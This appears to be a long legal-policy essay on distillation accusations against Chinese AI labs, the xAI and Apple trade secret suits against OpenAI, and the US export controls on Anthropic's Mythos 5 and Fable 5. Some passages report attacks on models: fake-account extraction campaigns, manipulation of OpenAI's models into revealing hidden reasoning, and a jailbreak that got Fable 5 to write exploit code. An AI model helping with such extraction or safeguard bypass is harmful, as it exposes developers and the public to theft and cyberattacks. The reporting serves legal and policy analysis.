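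Reasoning has transferred better. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of which included reasoning that its R1 model had helped produce. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without those examples, solved 47%. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but the result shows why a rival would want a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

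Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a distiller who collects answers about coding will see few refusals and can discard them. Distillation also doesn't copy filters that run outside the teacher. But the student's developer can add safeguards, and a teacher that refuses to discuss biological weapons supplies no answers about them to train on. Anthropic's statement includes no safety tests of the models it says the laboratories built.

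### The accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On February 23, 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of getting access anyway, through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

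Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a website on national security law.

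In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, dates the attack from April 22 to June 5, and CyberScoop reports 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily send as many, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt.

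In July the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which US export controls had kept off the market for part of June. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. On its website, Moonshot described K3 as somewhat behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

On September 8 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six Chinese AI firms, including the four that Anthropic had already named. The advisory listed which American models each firm had targeted since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies described millions of requests and alleged that the Chinese government was aware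 of the campaigns.

OpenAI made a more detailed accusation on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It describes an operation, first observed in early July, that manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing reasoning normally hidden from users. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

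TechInformed reported that none of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded by publication. China's Ministry of Commerce answered the September advisory a day later. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

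Most of the evidence is account records held by the accusers, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's claims about MiniMax are specific enough to be credible, particularly the claim that MiniMax switched to Anthropic's new model. OpenAI's published case against Moonshot is weaker. In its reply, the ministry disputes the accusations in general but does not explain any particular account.

### How much distillation explains

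The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic made the weaker claim that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Just Security likewise concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains came only partly from engineering.

The reported numbers give a rough idea of what distillation could have contributed. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens. Geng and Liu trained OpenLLaMA, a small model by today's standards, on a trillion tokens. So the exchanges couldn't replace the text from which a model learns language and general knowledge. But they could matter a great deal in later training, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach R1's skills to smaller models.

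The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek look modest by the same comparison, though DeepSeek may also have used other American models or accounts that Anthropic missed. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions but accepts that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also acknowledged in April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argues that companies relying on distillation may struggle as American developers get better at stopping it. This is a reasonable prediction for companies that need a constant supply of new answers, but stopping distillation doesn't remove what their existing models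 have already learned.

### What a developer could claim in court

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove. If a laboratory's employee opened a Claude account and accepted the terms, training a competing model on Claude's answers probably breached those terms. A laboratory that bought access from a reseller may never have accepted any terms. Anthropic would then have to show that the reseller was acting for the laboratory, or that the laboratory knowingly induced the reseller to break its agreement with Anthropic.

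Getting a remedy is a bigger problem. A court might find the ban preempted or anticompetitive. Anthropic would also have to prove how much business it lost, then collect the money from a company whose assets are mostly in China. SAS won damages for lost profits on its licence claim, but it did not get an order withdrawing the rival program.

Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which normally includes querying a product. Using fake identities could change the outcome, because the federal definition of "improper means" includes misrepresentation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a rival had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up one quote, but the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many might still be improper.

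Compulife's quotes, however, came from a database it kept secret, and a developer suing over distillation would have to identify a comparable secret. It can hardly claim the ordinary answers it sells to millions of customers, but the reasoning that OpenAI withholds is a better candidate.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated it by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. A laboratory that keeps opening accounts after Anthropic has banned it is in a similar position, particularly if Anthropic has sent it a warning. But the Act mainly compensates companies for the costs of an intrusion, and gives them no rights over a model trained on what the intruder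 collected.

Copyright offers less protection, because a model's answers usually have no human author. OpenAI would face the same difficulty under the federal ban on bypassing technical protections, which applies to measures that protect copyrighted works. Machine-written reasoning probably isn't copyrighted, and OpenAI also says that no one broke its encryption.

### Training on answers that someone else published

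Suppose Mara pays for ChatGPT and posts 100,000 of its answers online. Jonas, who has never had an account, downloads them and trains a competing model. Something similar happened in 2023, when developers trained a model called Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website.

Mara posted the answers but didn't train a competing model on them, so she may not have broken OpenAI's ban. Even if she broke another term, OpenAI couldn't enforce it against Jonas, because he has no contract with OpenAI. He hasn't entered OpenAI's computers, and the answers aren't secret, because Mara was free to publish them and did. OpenAI usually has no copyright in them either.

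Jonas's position changes if he arranged the collection. If he paid Mara to open accounts and ask questions he had designed, a court could treat her as his agent or hold him liable for inducing a breach.

The answer is less clear if Jonas has his own ChatGPT account. OpenAI's terms have defined "output" as what the service returns in response to the customer's own input. Under that definition, the ban on using output to develop competing models would not cover Mara's answers. OpenAI could write a broader definition, but it would bind only people who accept the terms.

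### The charge of inconsistency

Laboratories that object to distillation trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that US AI companies face multiple lawsuits over this. China's Ministry of Commerce accuses the United States of double standards and says American companies have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. According to Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry also complains that some American companies abuse their market position by imposing broad regional restrictions on users.

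The point about Chinese models is fairly weak where their developers permitted distillation. Alibaba released Qwen under a licence that allows it, while Anthropic's terms forbid it. The ministry's better argument is that a powerful company shouldn't be able to make distillation wrongful just by forbidding it in its terms.

Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and objects to the fake accounts and the use of its models to build rivals. *OpenAI and journalism* (OpenAI, 2024) defends training on publicly available internet material as fair use. US law gives these companies some support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because it served a very different purpose from the books. However, a distiller usually wants to offer the same service as the teacher model, as Ross did with Westlaw.

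But Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to download more than seven million pirated books for its library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The company is therefore in a poor position to argue that only its rivals obtained training material improperly. This inconsistency doesn't excuse a laboratory that used fake accounts, but it gives developers a reason to be careful about which legal theories they promote, as Henderson and Lemley pointed out about websites that ban scraping.

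### The White House memo and the bills

By 2025, Henderson and Lemley had found no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms, and the 2026 accusations came in company statements, disclosures to Congress and government notices. Anthropic's February 2026 statement lists better detection, stricter account checks, sharing evidence with other companies and making its outputs less useful for distillation, but not a lawsuit. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued a rival in February 2025, alleging that it had posed as a medical professional to extract the system's hidden instructions, rather than that it had trained a model on millions of the system's answers.

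Developers turned to the government partly because their private claims against foreign companies are weak. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) says computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably inadequate against large campaigns with state connections. Resellers can also replace banned accounts quickly, and Anthropic says one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law limits what American developers will tell each other about attacks.

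Kratsios signed memo NSTM-4 on April 23, 2026. It commits the administration to sharing information with developers, helping them coordinate their defences, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web describes it as a non-binding policy statement that came with no sanctions.

Two bills would go further: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or the BLADE Act. Both would require the government to identify foreign distillers and publish their names. They would also use the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods and technology without a licence.

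| | NSTM-4 | H.R. 8283 as introduced | BLADE Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Leaves measures open | A government committee votes on each company | The government must add every company it identifies |
| Blocking property under US control | Leaves measures open | The president may do so | The president must do so |
| Exception | None needed | The president can decline to act | The president can waive penalties after explaining why to Congress |
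| Last known status | Policy since April 23 | Not law by mid-November | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee on August 5 |

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, with amendments, by 43 votes to none (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on November 15. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, and any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

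Under H.R. 8283 as introduced, the committee would consider only attacks made after the government's first assessment. A laboratory accused in 2026 could therefore stay off the Entity List by stopping its attacks, although the president could still block its property. The BLADE Act also covers earlier attacks. Just Security prefers discretionary sanctions because the president can offer to withhold them in return for better behaviour. The BLADE Act's waiver preserves some of that bargaining power.

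A separate House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation. Johnson reports that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor, said Chinese companies could stay six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much. He gave no calculation, and the figures would be hard to verify without knowing how much distillation contributed to each model.

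Both sanctions bills define an attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit such training. The Center for Data Innovation criticises H.R. 8283 for relying on companies' terms of service. Neither bill explicitly requires those terms to be enforceable in court, so breaking a clause that a judge would refuse to enforce might still help put a foreign company on a sanctions list.

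The bills cover only foreign distillers, from any country, so they don't apply to Jonas if he is American. If he is foreign, H.R. 8283 probably still doesn't apply, because its definition refers to "querying" the model and he only downloaded Mara's answers. The BLADE Act refers to "extraction", which leaves a little more room to argue that his training counts. The government would still have to connect him to fraud, a bypassed restriction or a violation of the terms.

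The memo and both bills target extraction and the companies responsible. None would make a distilled model illegal to use or order its developer to delete it. Blocking a company's property could make it risky for American businesses to license or host its models, but the risk would apply equally to models it had built without distillation. Another laboratory could also download a distilled model's published weights and build on them without querying Claude or GPT. Just Security cites research suggesting that abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories are already spreading to others in this way.

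## xAI v. OpenAI: engineers who rebuild from memory

A laboratory can also learn how a rival builds its models by hiring the rival's staff. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI that September. Its main claim was under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the 2016 federal law that lets companies sue over stolen secrets.

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, but let xAI amend its complaint. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) and Belanger's *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (2026) report what xAI alleged about the eight:

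| Employee | Allegation | What was missing against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account; gave OpenAI a presentation containing secrets | Any sign that OpenAI asked for the code, received it, or knew the presentation contained secrets |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code and a recording of a staff meeting to his own device | Any sign that OpenAI encouraged this or that he used the files there (he said he had deleted them before starting) |
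| A finance executive | Learned about data centres at xAI, then took a job at OpenAI and answered xAI's questions with abuse | Any sign that he used xAI's secrets in the new job |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on their own devices and shared them with an unidentified third party | Any sign that OpenAI received them |
| One employee | Tried to open an xAI document about data centres after joining OpenAI | The attempt failed |
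| Two employees | Left xAI for OpenAI | Any claim that they took anything |

The same OpenAI recruiter had dealt with both Li and Fraiture. Four hours after Li downloaded the code, the recruiter sent him "nw!" on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. xAI took this to mean "no way!", while OpenAI said it meant "no worries". Lin held that even on xAI's reading, the message did not show that the recruiter had asked for the files or seen them.

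The finance executive's case is the closest to rebuilding from memory. He had no experience with AI data centres before xAI, so he had presumably learned what he knew about them there. Lin held that neither his background nor his hostility supported an inference that he had used xAI's secrets at OpenAI.

"Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. She thought that holding OpenAI responsible for what new employees did before joining would expose companies to liability whenever they hired someone who had taken files from an old job. She said xAI might still have valid claims against a couple of the employees.

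### The interview presentation

xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, because a company should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The amended complaint concentrated on Li's presentation, which he gave while he still worked for xAI.

Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15, 2026, in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. xAI had alleged that OpenAI was behind in the areas Li worked on, asked him to present a past project, and sent its own specialists to listen. His first slide carried the words "confidential material", and the presentation allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, the methods that had worked best and the problems it had run into.

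Lin found that this didn't show OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. xAI had not filed the slides or said whether Li displayed them. Even if the interviewers saw the label, they could have thought it referred to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential. Companies also mark a lot of information confidential that is sensitive but not a trade secret.

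She added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known. The Act covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and in her view a company acquires a secret only by doing something to get it, not by passively receiving it.

The ruling on knowledge seems sound, given how little xAI said about the slides. The ruling on passive receipt is more debatable, because a company that requests a technical presentation and sends specialists to hear it has taken an active part, though Lin regarded such requests as routine in hiring. Her reasoning wouldn't protect a laboratory that knowingly trained a model with a secret it had heard in an interview, because that would be use of the secret.

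OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, commentary by a trade secret lawyer, says that to recover fees, a trade secret defendant must show both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive.

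### The suit against Li

xAI had sued Li separately on August 28, 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breach of contract, trade secret theft, fraud and violating a California computer-access law. Li was one of xAI's first engineers. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that he sold about $7 million of company shares in July 2025, copied its secrets on the day of the second sale and resigned three days later. xAI says it found the copying in its security logs on August 11, and that Li admitted it in meetings and in a handwritten note.

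The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. In the civil case, Li invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. When xAI later asked Lin to draw conclusions about OpenAI from Li's silence, she replied that his silence could not show what OpenAI knew.

In September 2025 xAI won a temporary order that barred Li from any job at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its confidential information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew his job offer. This may have protected xAI's secrets, but it also weakened the case against OpenAI, since Li never started work there and could hardly have used the secrets on the job.

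### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, less than a month after Lin's final ruling. Its case is about hardware, but it shows what a stronger complaint looks like. The defendants include two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Beck Reed Riden reports several allegations of a kind that xAI's complaint lacked:

- Liu kept an Apple laptop and used a software bug to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI.
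- Tan asked job candidates about unreleased products by code name and told them to bring "actual parts" to interviews.
- Tan and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document about its security checks on departing staff.
- OpenAI or its hardware subsidiary, io Products, had an Apple supplier carry out Apple's secret metal-finishing technique by misleading it into thinking Apple had agreed.

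If Apple can prove these claims, OpenAI did much more than listen to a candidate. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI replies that it neither has nor wants any of Apple's secrets. In August, it asked the court to dismiss the case.

Apple also says that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI (MacRumors, *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2026). Lemley, the law professor who studied AI terms of use with Henderson, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of people from a competitor is legal in California, but that using documents they took would be a problem (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

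On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to answer some of Apple's requests for records quickly and allowed Apple to question three people under oath, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using the disputed secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

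OpenAI has also accused a former employee of taking its files to Apple and may file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. By October 28 Davila had granted Apple access to still more information, including details of OpenAI's recruitment practices (AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). The case may end without a final ruling. Apple settled a similar suit against the chip startup Rivos, and the self-driving car company Waymo settled one against Uber (JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*, 2026).

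### Why independent discovery is lawful

Trade secret law permits independent derivation, so xAI would have no claim if OpenAI's engineers worked out xAI's training recipe through their own experiments, even if the two recipes were identical. The Supreme Court has explained why the law allows this in two decisions.

In *Kewanee*, the dispute over radiation-detecting crystals, the Court considered whether state trade secret law conflicted with federal patent law. If trade secrets were protected as strongly as patents, inventors would have less reason to publish their inventions. The Court upheld state trade secret law largely because it offered weaker protection than a patent and left everyone free to discover the secret honestly.

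In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law against copying boat hulls by using a finished boat to make a mould. Bonito had already sold a fibreglass boat for years without applying for a patent on the hull when Florida passed the law. The Court objected that the law gave unpatented designs protection much like a patent's, without requiring an inventive design or setting a time limit. The Court also regarded reverse engineering as a source of new inventions and thought the threat of it encouraged inventors to seek patents.

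Both decisions limit the states, not Congress. Congress passed a law protecting original boat hull designs in 1998 and could pass a similar one for AI models. But even the boat law forbids only copying, so a builder who independently arrives at the same hull doesn't infringe.

### Memory, skill and the right to change jobs

Trade secret law can cover what an engineer remembers, even if he takes no files. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), insurance salesmen left an agency for a competitor, and one of them approached clients using information he had memorised. Washington's Supreme Court held that a secret client list is still a trade secret when someone memorises it. The federal definition of a trade secret similarly covers intangible information, however it is stored.

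But workers may keep their general skill, knowledge and experience, including what they learned at an employer's expense. Otherwise, an experienced engineer could hardly work for anyone else in the field. General skill is hard to separate from trade secrets, so courts look at how specific the information is, how widely people in the field know it, and whether the worker knew it before taking the job.

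In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a California appeals court rejected a startup's claim over engineers Apple had hired. As Beck Reed Riden explains, the court reasoned that suing former employees for using their own knowledge would impose a non-compete agreement on them after the fact. OpenAI can cite the ruling against Apple. If a court read the decision very broadly, memorised secrets would have almost no protection in California. It makes more sense as a rule about general knowledge, since the state's trade secret statute has no exception for memory.

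Some states let an employer sue before a former employee has disclosed any secrets, under a theory called inevitable disclosure. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a manager who knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans left for Quaker, which sold competing drinks. The Seventh Circuit, applying Illinois law, thought he could not do the new job without relying on those plans, and it upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months.

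California courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, under which a court can bar someone from a new job because they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets there. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), an appeals court held that the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a promise not to compete, and state law makes most such promises void. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also requires a judge who restricts someone's new job to have evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely that they know it. xAI could keep Li out of OpenAI because it alleged that he had copied files, not because he knew how Grok worked.

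### Four things an engineer might remember

Suppose Elena leaves one California laboratory for another. She takes no files, but she has signed an agreement to keep her old employer's secrets.

An engineer who changes jobs can use a training method she remembers if it appears in a published paper, even if she first learned it at her old job, because anyone can read the paper. Her old employer's unpublished discovery that the method fails on very large models could still be a trade secret.

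She also remembers that her old employer's best model was trained on 62% web text, 23% code and 15% mathematics. If the laboratory found this mixture through costly experiments and kept it secret, she may not use it or tell her new colleagues. Rounding the numbers to 60, 25 and 15 wouldn't help, because most of the value lies in knowing the approximate proportions. Her colleagues may run their own experiments and arrive at the same mixture, but Elena should stay out of that work, since her suggestions could steer it.

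The list of failed experiments is a harder case. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most states have adopted, says that research proving a process won't work can be a secret, because it can save a competitor a lot of money. So Elena shouldn't write out the list for her new employer. But nobody can make her forget it, and it would be absurd to require her to repeat experiments she knows will fail. If she quietly avoids them, her old employer will probably never be able to prove it. The safest arrangement is for someone else to choose the experiments in that area.

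Finally, she has a general sense of what works. She can tell from a graph when a training run is going wrong, and she knows that cleaning the data often helps more than redesigning the model. This is a skill, which she is free to use anywhere. It may also be the most valuable thing she brings, which is why laboratories pay so much for experienced engineers, even those who reveal no secrets.

Her new employer's liability depends on what it knows. If she passes off the data mixture as her own idea, the company may be innocent at first. Once her old employer sends a credible warning, continuing to use the mixture becomes much riskier. Altai's knowledge of Arney's theft similarly exposed it to a claim over its rewritten program.

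### Proving that a secret went into a model

Elena's old employer would have to prove that the new model relied on its mixture, and a finished model doesn't show this directly. In *The Black Box Problem*, the same trade secret lawyer suggests looking for indirect evidence, as courts have done with other software. In one case, the rival's program had the same odd bugs as the original. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a competitor demonstrated advanced self-driving technology ten weeks after a WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction.

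Speed is weaker evidence of theft in language models, because many laboratories work on the same problems and publish some of their findings. Chai Discovery rebuilt AlphaFold 3 in four months from a paper and public data, and no one accused it of theft. Training records and internal messages would be better evidence, but a plaintiff normally gets those only if its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and xAI's did not.

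### What a court can order after training

Suppose the old employer proves that Elena's new laboratory knowingly used the mixture to train a $100 million model. A court can easily order the laboratory to delete its notes about the mixture and stop using the mixture in future training. The existing model is harder to remedy, because nobody can remove the mixture's influence from the weights without retraining.

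The court could forbid the laboratory to sell or run the model. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, such an order can last long enough to remove the unfair head start, even if the secret has since become public. If the laboratory would have needed three months to find the mixture on its own, a three-month ban would roughly cancel the advantage, and a permanent ban would punish it for much more than it took.

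Deleting the model is the most drastic remedy. In a 2021 privacy settlement, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. The settlement shows that an order to destroy a model is workable, but no published US decision appears to have ordered the destruction of a large language model over a trade secret. A judge would be more likely to consider deletion if the secret accounted for most of the model's value, as with stolen weights, than if it had made training slightly more efficient.

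In exceptional circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court allow continued use of a trade secret in return for a royalty. That might suit a model that hospitals or other businesses already depend on.

The old employer can also claim its losses and whatever the laboratory gained unjustly. If the laboratory avoided $6 million of experiments, a court could treat that as the gain. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court could add up to twice that amount, for a total of up to $18 million. Courts disagree about awarding avoided costs. The Seventh Circuit upheld a $140 million award on that basis in *Epic v. Tata* (2020), but in *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023) the Second Circuit overturned an award of about $285 million, partly because the owner still had its secret and an injunction protected it.

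These remedies work poorly once the laboratory has published the weights. A court can order the laboratory to take down its copy, but thousands of other people may have one. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court held that Intel had not used the secrets in a program's source code merely by running the finished program. It compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without knowing the recipe. By the same reasoning, people who download and run Elena's model are probably not using the secret mixture, because the weights don't reveal what it was.

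## Mythos 5 and Fable 5: export controls on named models

A government can restrict a model even if its developer has no legal claim against anyone. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic intended Mythos 5 for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was essentially the same model, with safeguards to stop the public from using it for hacking.

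Researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., giving the company 90 minutes to comply.

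### What the letter covered

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transfer that needed a licence:

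- sending or taking a model out of the United States;
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- transferring it within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, including an Anthropic employee.

Anthropic understood this to cover all use of the models by foreigners. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

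Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson) cites an export control expert who said the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use the product.

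Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter, and the department has often used these letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China. Section 744.22 concerns a list of countries that includes China and Russia, but Lutnick's order also covered people from close allies. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some basis for concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

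Lutnick probably did not cite 4E091, a classification for the weights of advanced AI models, although Smart AI Trends (2026), an anonymous blog, reported that he did. Mayer Brown lists only the two provisions above as substantive grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which discusses the letter as Bloomberg published it, identifies the same two. It treats classification as an alternative that the department could have tried, but an unlikely one because the government had abandoned the rule that created 4E091.

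### How access returned

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without such a technique. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the breach enabled a working cyber weapon. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

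On June 26 Lutnick allowed a set of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

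Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada and a platform that depended on Fable 5, had sued the government on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. The government could argue that there was nothing left to vacate. Legion's best answer would be that Lutnick had kept the option of reimposing the controls.

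### Is answering a prompt an export?

If an engineer in Boston gives controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, US law treats this as an export to Canada. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", which the regulations define as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. But Fable's users sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, without ever receiving the model's weights or code.

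*Harvard Law Review* finds little support for treating this as a release. In a 2016 rule, the department said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The definition also excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the department's website still carried opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 advising companies that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, a step that would have been unnecessary if the controls already applied.

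The department could reply that access is equivalent to release because of the risk of distillation. But distillation resembles the laborious reconstruction in the object code example, where the possibility of it doesn't count as a release.

Rozenshtein offers a more promising theory. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer containing parts of a cyber weapon might itself be controlled. This would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify banning every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

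In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's broader case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. That is a good argument for controlling the weights, which someone could copy to a server abroad, but it doesn't establish that a user in Toronto receives the weights by asking Fable a question.

### Which foreign models do US rules cover?

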